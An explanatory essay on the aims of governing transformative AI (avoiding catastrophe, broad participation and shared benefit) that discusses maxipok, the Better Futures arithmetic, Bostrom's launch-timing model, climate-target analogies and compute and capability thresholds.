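# The goals of governing transformative AI: avoiding catastrophe, broad participation and shared benefit

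## The three aims and where they come from

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of laws, agreements, company policies and norms that people use to steer how AI is built and used. Besides governments, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, count technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations among those who govern, because their arrangements also shape what happens. Most statements of the purpose of AI governance include three aims: avoiding catastrophe, giving many people and countries a say, and spreading the gains widely.

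A goal of governance is a state of the world that someone wants to bring about. A rule tells particular people what they must or must not do, and an institution is a body that makes rules, enforces them or gathers the knowledge behind them. On the roads, fewer deaths is a goal, a speed limit is a rule and the traffic police are an institution. UN Secretary-General Guterres's speech opening the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026 includes all three. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres named as a goal AI that is "safer, fairer, more accessible and more ethical". He also proposed a rule that no company should deploy a system that children can reach without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. The Dialogue, where every country has a seat, is an institution.

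People judge a rule by whether it serves its goal. If drivers obey a speed limit but deaths keep rising, the limit needs changing. People can also back the same rule for different goals. Mandatory testing of AI models appeals both to someone who fears human extinction and to someone who mainly wants customers to trust the product, but they will disagree as soon as they have to decide what to test for.

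### Transformative AI, superintelligence and existential catastrophe

Transformative AI is AI that changes society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky set out the idea in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, to explain what Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wanted to work on. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how AI could change business and surveillance in ways that permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, but places even these effects far below the industrial revolution in scale. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it.

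Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *Transformative AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning, states that "transformative" describes an AI's effects, while "superintelligent" describes its abilities. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent if it remade the economy, as the steam engine did, while remaining worse than people at many things. A superintelligence that its owners never switched on would not be transformative.

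Bostrom and colleagues had the strong version in mind. In their scenario, cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, early versions quickly build better ones, and economic growth speeds up, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. They assumed, without arguing for it, that such machines would arrive this century. By July 2026, a United Nations panel of forty experts was assessing evidence on part of this scenario. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. It also warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

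An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. That loss could happen even if nobody died, for example if a worldwide dictatorship used AI to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow.

In a 2017 talk, Dafoe, the political scientist among the three authors, used some arithmetic to argue for giving this kind of disaster its own category. If only a billion people live on Earth at any time, each for about a hundred years, and humanity lasts another billion years, there will be ten thousand trillion future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction has a very large expected value. Dafoe offered the numbers as an aid to thinking and asked his audience not to take them too seriously. The argument depends on giving weight to people who do not yet exist. Someone who gives them none still has the lives of everyone now alive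 to worry about, but loses the reason for treating extinction as vastly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone.

Official usage of "catastrophe" is looser. The United Nations panel warned of "catastrophic outcomes", and its examples ranged from the malicious use of biotechnology to fraud and financial manipulation. Two negotiators can therefore both agree to avoid catastrophe while one means extinction and the other means widespread bank fraud.

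### How the aims come apart

Participation is a real opportunity for people to influence a decision that affects them. Benefit sharing means arrangements that give people or countries other than the developers a share of the money, access or capability that a technology yields. Both can be called "inclusive", which makes them easy to confuse, but people can have one without the other.

People can benefit from AI without having a say in how it is governed. The United Nations panel described how countries that rely on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. For example, a health ministry might use a foreign company's model to answer patients' questions. Patients may well be better off, but the ministry would have had no part in choosing the safeguards. These may work badly for its population, since the panel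 found that current models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

Broad participation, in turn, does not make anyone safe. The residents of a town can vote in a fair referendum to build on a flood plain, and their houses will still be at risk of flooding. Every country had a seat at the Geneva meeting, yet in interviews carried in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) on the eve of the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

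People can also be safe without gaining anything. A worldwide ban on the most dangerous systems, if it held, would protect a farmer in Malawi as fully as a programmer in California. But it would not make the farmer richer, and it might well deprive her of a cure or a better harvest that the banned systems would have produced.

The aims differ in principle but overlap in practice. Wealth gives people influence, and people with influence tend to use it to secure a share of the wealth. The worldwide dictatorship described above would defeat both the first and second aims.

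### The combination in principles, charters and speeches

Bostrom and his two coauthors stated their overarching objective as "a widely appealing and inclusive near- and long-term future", one in which humanity eventually achieves its potential and shows consideration for all beings whose interests are at stake. This implies avoiding catastrophe, since an extinct humanity cannot achieve its potential. The word "inclusive" covers the other two aims, since it could mean that everyone does well in this future or that everyone helped to choose it. They called this statement a "vague aspirational formulation". Their clearer, more detailed scheme places AI safety under "efficiency", along with everything else that protects or increases the total benefits, and the distribution of those benefits under "allocation".

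Earlier lists of principles put safety and sharing side by side in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers and others, and more than 5,000 people have signed them. Of the 23 principles, one calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", two call for sharing AI's benefits and prosperity, and the last reserves superintelligence "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Participation gets much less attention. The principle on human control covers whether people or machines decide, but doesn't specify which people. The principle that comes closest to public participation is that the power of advanced AI should respect the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends.

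*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, an early critique, argues that a promise of shared benefit could be kept with subsistence payments to people who lose their jobs, and that without transparency the public must trust a technological elite to interpret the promise more generously. The objection seems right. A promised share is a weak guarantee if somebody else decides its size, which is one practical reason for wanting a say as well.

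OpenAI's 2018 Charter committed the company to "broadly distributed benefits" and "long-term safety". As part of the safety commitment, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and caution and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI uses this term for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter made no comparable commitment about the public's role. It declared that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, but a fiduciary can act for people's benefit without consulting them, as a trustee does when investing a child's inheritance.

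Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's US tax filings. The first, for 2016 and 2017, combined safe AI with benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and a wish to share plans openly as part of a larger community. OpenAI dropped the line about openness first, in 2018. In its filing for 2024, it also dropped its references to safety and even distribution, leaving a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI answered that the new wording served the same goal, and that it still planned to build safe systems and share the benefits. Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar of non-profit accountability who noticed the change, replied that boards are hard to hold to an aim that their mission does not mention. Although a mission statement is poor evidence of what a company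 does, it is better evidence of what outsiders can later demand of it, and on that point Ebrahim has the stronger case.

More recent documents give participation a larger place. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people have signed it. The statement does not call for sharing the gains, which OpenAI's Charter emphasizes more than a public voice. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that democratic processes, and not AI laboratories alone, should settle key decisions about AI, though he did not specify a procedure for this. He also made commitments to universal prosperity and to preventing catastrophic harm.

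Guterres ended his Geneva speech by calling for a future of AI "by humanity, with humanity and for all humanity". The middle phrase is about participation and the last is about benefit. Safety is not in the slogan, but it was the first of the four priorities he had just listed. So by 2026 an official speaker could take the combination of the three aims for granted. But these few documents are weak evidence that the wider world wants the same things, because they come mostly from people who know one another's work.

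### Risk externality, legitimacy and framing

Much of the case for combining the aims rests on risk externality, the danger that an activity imposes on people who neither chose it nor profit from it. A driver who speeds down a residential street gets home two minutes earlier, but children on the pavement bear part of the risk. Guterres raised this objection to AI when he described an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". Bostrom and colleagues see the danger that superintelligence would pose to everyone alive as a reason to give everyone some of the gains. It could equally be a reason to give everyone a vote, or to forbid the activity, as the law forbids speeding. The externality shows that the people at risk are owed something, but further argument is needed to decide which of these it should be.

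A decision has legitimacy when those subject to it have good reason to accept it even if they disagree. Footballers accept a penalty they dispute because an appointed referee gave it, but they would not accept the same call from the opposing manager, even if it were correct. No one elected the referee, so participation is only one source of legitimacy. Others include fair appointment and known competence. Legitimacy also does not guarantee good results. Dafoe pointed out that many people regard the UN General Assembly as legitimate because each country has a vote, but that it is not necessarily the most effective international body. He added that the people who hold power may reject an ideal scheme, so whoever designs one also has to win them over.

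Framing an issue means emphasizing one aspect of it, which with AI usually involves choosing between different true facts. Dafoe recalled a mealtime conversation in which one person asked why anyone should build AI if it was so risky, and another asked how it might help cure diseases. Governments also choose what to emphasize. In the summit declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in February, the signatories wanted AI's benefits "shared by humanity" and discussed security in mild terms, without mentioning catastrophe. Readers of that declaration and readers of Bengio's interview could form quite different ideas of what AI governance is for.

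### One goal or a list

The aims can conflict, as they do over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The United Nations panel noted that such models let a country keep sensitive data at home and adapt the system to local needs, and that the producer cannot withdraw them. It also noted that users can remove the safeguards, and that the producer can then neither see the misuse nor stop it. Releasing such a model therefore widens access and local control but makes everyone somewhat less safe. Altman conceded a similar tension when he foresaw periods in which OpenAI might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

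The aims may also support one another. A country that shares in the gains has something to lose if a reckless developer causes a disaster, and people who helped set a limit may be more willing to keep to it. The three aims would form a single coherent goal if pursuing one usually advanced the others, or if people could agree on how to rank them when they conflict. Otherwise they would be a list of competing aims, and each party could endorse "safe, inclusive and beneficial" AI while planning to give up a different part of it.

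## Ranking safety against positive goals

People who support all three aims still have to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Suppose governments are considering a treaty that would let only a few licensed companies in two countries train the most capable AI models. The treaty would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, but every other country would lose its say over the technology and much of its share of the gains. Whether governments should sign depends on how they combine the aims, which they can do in four main ways.

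One approach is to give safety strict priority. On this view, governments should sign the treaty, because no amount of benefit or participation outweighs a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Broad participation and shared benefit matter only for choosing between equally safe treaties.

Another approach is a weighted trade-off, which puts the aims on a single scale. Under it, governments should sign the treaty only if one percentage point of safety is worth more than everything the excluded countries would lose. This comparison requires estimating both amounts, so people who agree on the method may still disagree about the treaty.

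In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes putting safety first and deciding later what else to aim for. He argues that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level, then take as long as it needs to reflect on what kind of future it wants (the "long reflection"), and only then pursue that future. Someone who agrees with Ord could sign a treaty that expires after twenty years, but would find it harder to accept one that permanently excluded other countries, because it would settle part of the question before the reflection began.

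Finally, people can value benefit and participation as means to safety. Their value then depends on how the excluded countries would react. If those countries would build their own models in secret, the treaty is less safe than it looks, and governments should offer them a share or a vote to keep them in it. If they are too weak to build models, there is no safety reason to offer them anything, and the farmer in Malawi would get nothing.

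### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom stated the best-known version of strict priority in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). His rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for pursuing the impartial good, so it does not cover everything that people owe to their families or friends.

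The rule rests partly on the enormous number of possible future lives, which Dafoe illustrated with his arithmetic. It also requires that futures without a catastrophe differ little in value compared with the gap between them and a catastrophe. Otherwise someone could do as much good by improving the future as by securing it. Bostrom accepted this condition, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones.

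MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, reject the rule because they think this condition is false. In their main example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, keeping separate governments has an expected value of 99, compared with 95 for the world government, but anyone who follows maxipok has to choose the world government.

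*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a longer paper on the same theme, splits the effect of any action into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of a future without one. The second is the change in that value, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the example, the first part is +1 and the second is -5. Maxipok is a safe guide only if the second part is always small.

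There are three arguments that futures in which humanity survives differ little in value. The first is that any decent civilisation will in time discover what is good and move towards it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The second is that value has a ceiling, and that a free, peaceful and happy world would already be close to it. This is intuitive, since few people would give up such a world for a 0.1% chance of something even better. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. The third is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than nearly all others, so every future that misses it is almost worthless by comparison. But different groups may divide the resources between them, and any share, from none to all, could then go to the best use. This reply is the most convincing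 of the three, because history suggests that control will be divided. Divided control also counts against the idea that every decent civilisation ends up in the same place.

### The Better Futures arithmetic

The philosopher MacAskill argued in 2025 that the quality of the future deserves about as much attention as humanity's survival. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first in a series of essays for the research group Forethought, he treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers: the chance that humanity survives this century without a catastrophe, and how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

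MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80% and the value of a surviving future below 10% of the best possible. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making a surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

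The result depends heavily on the inputs. The first three rows below are MacAskill's, and the others apply his formula to less favourable assumptions.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
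| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

Full value beats certain survival whenever the first number is larger than the second. Two groups will therefore reject MacAskill's conclusion. The first group thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and also expects companies to build it. This group belongs in the bottom row. The second group thinks a world without war, poverty or disease would be nearly as good as a world can get, which puts it in the row above. MacAskill replies that such a world may seem close to ideal only because people compare it with the present, and that the best feasible futures could be far better. Nobody can measure how much better, and the 10% is more a judgement about value than a forecast.

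The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about definitions. A future stuck forever at 10% of its possible value would seem to be an existential catastrophe, since most of humanity's potential would be lost. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essays, sets a much lower bar for survival, which requires only avoiding a near-total loss of value. If Bostrom's rule covers a permanent 10% future, he and MacAskill would both want to prevent it. They would still disagree about smaller losses, like the 5% in the world government example.

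The ratio of 36 also compares two complete solutions, and nobody can deliver either. Governments and donors need to know how much progress a given effort would make. Suppose a sum of money would remove one hundredth of the risk to survival, adding 0.0002 to expected value. To do as much good by improving the future instead, the same money would have to close only about one part in 3,600 of the gap between 10% and full value. That fraction is small, but the effect of trying could easily be zero or negative. Researchers can test whether a safeguard stops a model from helping to design a weapon, but they have no way to check whether a reform made today will still be doing good in a thousand years.

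Forethought presents tractability as the strongest objection to the whole approach, which is why MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". But he argues that work on the quality of the distant future is probably more neglected, because most people already have selfish reasons to prevent disasters that might kill them. He also argues that a world that only just escapes extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so saving it is worth somewhat less than the simple sum implies.

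These sums measure total value, but they don't directly measure who enjoys it or who chose it. A future in which ten families owned everything would score well if it contained enough happiness. MacAskill names concentration of human power as one of the most promising problems to work on, but in his model participation counts only if it leads to better results. Someone who thinks people are owed a say regardless of the results would have to add a third number and defend its weight.

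### The cost of delay

Making technology safe often delays it, and people die during the delay. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a utilitarian argument for hurrying. If advanced technology could one day support enormous numbers of happy people, each year of delay prevents many of them from ever living. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overwhelming priority, because even a small reduction can outweigh a long delay. If humanity could last another billion years, as in Dafoe's illustration, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point adds ten million years to its expected future. A hundred-year delay to gain that point would lose about a hundred-thousandth as much.

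More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) asked in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what follows if only people who are already alive count. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, but with it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence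 raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while research makes the system safer. In the basic version of this model, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. Take a starting risk of 50%:

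- If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little.
- If research cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and the launch still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone.
- If research cuts it by 90% a year, a wait of about 20 months brings the risk down to 1%.

Further refinements change these dates but not the overall pattern. Caring less about the distant future or being averse to gambling with one's life usually lengthens the wait, while a large improvement in the quality of life tends to shorten it. The most useful refinement accounts for when safety research is most productive. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can examine the actual system, so in many versions of the model the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop it quickly and then pause for months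 or a few years before full deployment.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden afterwards. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep using that system after the pause ends. Partly for these reasons, he says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

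The most common objection concerns whose interests the model counts. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that he cares about future generations, a concern the model cannot represent. Once future generations count, the arithmetic of 2003 applies again and even long delays seem to lose little. Binder's earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives some idea of how much difference this makes. It weighs the danger of a launch against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder concluded that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger ones.

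Bostrom answered such critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the restriction to existing people all things considered, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complex view. He added that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they serve all possible future people equally. That fairly describes most budgets, but it is a weak defence of the model because a government can spend most of its money on living citizens and still care whether anyone comes after them.

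Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the model leaves out much of what living people want, including that their children be happy, that the world not end, and that they live in a world they understand, which he suggested they may want too. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. Other readers said the model omits the possibility that a small group might use superintelligence to hold everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Readers also objected that ordinary longevity research might save many of the same lives without the danger. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far.

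Haggstrom's other objection is about participation. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom's own analysis strengthens this objection, because he finds that the old, the sick and the poor would gain from an earlier launch, while young and comfortable people would do better to wait. Averaging over both groups hides this conflict of interest, and calculating life expectancy more precisely wouldn't settle which group should get its way.

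The objections do not refute the point that delay harms people, so a safety measure that takes ten years needs to produce a real reduction in risk. The 97% figure does not measure how much danger a government may impose on its people.

### Agreeing on disasters and disagreeing about ideals

Ord's sequence is attractive for negotiators because people with different religions and politics can agree that extinction would be terrible without agreeing on what a good future looks like. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay surveying ideas of a good world after artificial general intelligence, argues that nearly all value systems condemn extinction, mass suffering and permanent disempowerment, whereas any positive goal requires judgements on which people differ widely. Many past utopias now look dystopian, which is another reason to be cautious about positive goals.

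But people agree less about disasters than they seem to, and agreeing on the worst outcome resolves little when preventing it means sacrificing something else. Bostrom regards the death of everyone now alive from age and disease as something close to a disaster, while Haggstrom thinks that rushing to prevent it could cause a worse one. Some people would welcome the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example as a rescue, and others would fight it as a tyranny.

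The goal of avoiding disaster also gives too little direction, because an enormous range of futures would meet it. If superintelligence were perfectly safe, negotiators would still have to decide who owns it. The same essay criticises the popular promise that AI will cure cancer and solve energy problems, because that promise doesn't address the hard questions. Even in a very rich world, people would compete for status and power, which more production can't supply to everyone.

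Putting safety first and reflection later postpones these questions but does not avoid them completely. Whoever makes the world safe will acquire power in the process, and may not give it up when the time for reflection comes. The reflection might also never end. Bostrom describes a similar risk with superintelligence, where the people who control its launch could keep deciding "not today", each time for sensible reasons, until a temporary delay had become permanent.

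MacAskill proposes aiming for a good intermediate state, which he calls viatopia. Forethought describes it as a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views flourish, many possible futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. People can pursue this positive goal without knowing what the best future is.

Other proposals also describe either a destination or the conditions for reaching a good one. A bargain in which humans and their AI successors divide the universe is a destination, while liberal pluralism, in which groups live by their own values and anyone may leave, is a set of conditions. Conditions are more practical goals for governance because they require less agreement and governments already know how to create some of them, such as courts and rights. But they still need enforcement. A right to leave is worthless unless someone can stop a powerful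 state or AI system from keeping people in, and nobody can leave the reach of that enforcer.

Another proposal treats benefit as a means to safety. The argument is that if AI makes everyone much richer, each side will gain little from fighting over a larger share compared with what it could lose. This works only if people care more about how much they have than about having more than their rivals, which is doubtful for governments competing over military power. It also offers little protection in the years before that wealth arrives, when a lead in AI may be most valuable.

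In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) try to turn positive goals into instructions for governments. They argue that governance should advance human flourishing, which in their view requires stable democracy and economic empowerment. Three of their six tasks are protective, namely reducing the harms of making and using AI, blocking bad actors, and keeping human mastery over new capabilities. The other three are to steer AI towards public goods, invest in people's skills, and strengthen democratic control. Together, the tasks cover avoiding catastrophe, broad participation and shared benefit. Allen and colleagues also reject the choice between addressing present harms and existential dangers, and would make different institutions responsible for each. This division helps when the tasks draw on separate budgets, but it doesn't settle what a government should do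 when a single decision, such as the treaty at the start of this section, helps with one task and harms another.

Gwyn Glasser took the opposite approach in *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. Glasser wanted a shared list of objectives like the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so that governments could measure their readiness and see which actions depend on which. Glasser collected the measures recommended in about 50 overviews, grouped them by purpose, and revised the groups with comments from six experts. The result has three goals: to develop the means of making AI safe, to ensure that the AI in use is safe, and to make society resilient to disruption. Under these come nine subgoals:

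1. develop the technical means to create safe AI
2. establish best practices for creating it
3. give regulators visibility into what developers are doing
4. increase government control of AI
5. secure AI from bad actors
6. give frontier developers incentives to make safe AI
7. build resilience to disruption
8. build resilience to catastrophe
9. take cross-cutting measures that support several of the others

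The ninth is more a category for leftovers than an objective. None of the nine is about sharing benefits or giving the public a say, although the Sustainable Development Goals begin with ending poverty. This is partly because Glasser searched for ways to reduce risk and tried to include only what most experts would accept. That standard therefore gives some support to the idea that it is easier to agree on protection than on ideals. A government could meet every subgoal while its citizens had no influence over AI and received none of the gains.

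## Setting a limit: temperature targets and AI capability thresholds

People can agree that a disaster is worth preventing and still not know where to set the limit. Drivers need a specific speed limit, and anyone who wants to check a promise of safe AI needs something similar. Governments have long experience with this problem in climate policy, where they took 23 years to get from agreeing to prevent "dangerous" climate change to naming a limit of 1.5°C.

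### From "dangerous" to 1.5°C

In Article 2 of the 1992 UN climate convention, governments set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They did not define "dangerous", and added only that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should be safe and economic development should be able to continue. Nearly all governments signed, probably in part because they could do so without knowing what they would have to give up.

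The 2°C limit came from outside the climate convention. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate beyond anything in the past several hundred thousand years. European Union ministers adopted 2°C as a ceiling in 1996, and the members of the convention followed in 2010. Small island states objected that 2°C would leave some of them under water. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments therefore agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C.

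Scientists can describe the damage at each level of warming, but whether avoiding it justifies the cost of a stricter limit is a political question. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, projected that the world would lose 70–90% of its coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. The island states could press for the stricter limit because every country had a seat at the negotiations, so in this case broad participation helped to tighten a safety target.

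### From temperature to tonnes

Governments can't control the world's temperature directly, so a temperature target is useful only if someone can translate it into things they do control. This is fairly easy for carbon dioxide because warming is roughly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted. The relationship holds because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries and two effects nearly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of emissions as total emissions rise. In 2021 the IPCC put the ratio at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63.

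A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions, which researchers call the carbon budget. In simplified form, they calculate what is left of it as follows:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − further warming expected from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne

The latest figures come from the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published on 10 November. The remaining budget for 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes of CO2. Emissions in 2026 will be about 43.3 billion tonnes, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and 5.1 billion from deforestation and other changes in land use. At that rate the budget will last 150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, it would last twice as long, or about seven years. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, emitting the entire remaining budget would add less than 0.07°C.

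The figure of 150 billion is less exact than it looks. A year earlier the same researchers had put the budget at 170 billion tonnes. Subtracting a year's emissions from that would leave about 127 billion, so they must have revised their estimate upwards. The budget also depends on how much risk people will accept. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that emitting another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 would give an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, while a two-in-three chance would allow only 400 billion. Choosing between those odds means judging how much danger to impose on other people.

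### Fairness as burden sharing

Setting a carbon budget raises the question of who may use it. Dividing 150 billion tonnes equally would give each person alive about 18 tonnes. The average American emits that much from fossil fuels in a little over a year, and the average Indian in about eight years.

Governments never agreed on such a division. In 1992 they agreed instead on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that every country must help, but those that did more to cause the problem and can afford more should do more. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 they turned this principle into binding cuts for industrialised countries alone. The United States never ratified it, and China, which had no binding target, now produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions. Under the Paris Agreement every country sets its own target, and nobody can penalise a country for missing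 it. Governments now invoke differentiated responsibility mostly in arguments about money.

Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and reached that sum two years late. At the 2024 summit in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. The decision includes that figure only as an amount for "all actors", including private investors, to work towards.

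Some of the harm from climate change has already happened or can no longer be prevented. Negotiators call this loss and damage. In 2022 they agreed to set up a fund for it, and donors pledged less than a billion dollars in its first years. Rich countries had made sure in 2015 that the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage would give no basis for liability or compensation, so they pay as donors, although much of the harm is a clear case of risk externality.

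Restraint also hurts some groups within countries, such as coal miners and the towns that depend on them. A just transition protects these people while the economy changes. At Belém in November 2025, governments agreed to develop an international mechanism for this purpose and called for efforts to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035. They left the mechanism's design to the November 2026 summit, planned for Antalya, Turkey, with Australia leading the negotiations.

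All these measures divide costs. Nobody has to distribute the main benefit, a stable climate, because every country gets it whether or not it paid. Fairness in climate policy has therefore mainly meant burden sharing.

### Limits on computing power and on abilities

Designers of AI treaties have most often proposed capping training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found two reasons for this choice. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so inspectors could count them.

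But the proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference that looks much wider than the disagreement between 1.5°C and 2°C. Reporting rules in a US executive order, since revoked, started higher still, at 10²⁶. Some proposals had several tiers. Under one draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could train any above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

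A compute threshold also becomes outdated, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Each year, models trained just under the threshold are more capable. One proposal would have governments review the threshold annually in Geneva, while other researchers thought it might need revision every couple of months. The carbon budget doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much now as it did in 1992.

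A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stronger protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because the company could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Such a threshold is more closely tied to harm than a count of operations is, but it requires tests for the ability, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability.

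Test results are also hard to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of weapons knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. He suggests planning backwards from evidence that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Other researchers would put the burden of proof on developers, requiring them to show that a model is safe before going further. While the tests remain this weak, neither side can prove much, so who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the threshold itself.

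### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. It does not set a numerical limit.

The statement is vague, like the 1992 climate convention. But emissions continued while governments argued about what "dangerous" meant, whereas under the statement development would stop until the argument was over, so delay would favour the cautious side.

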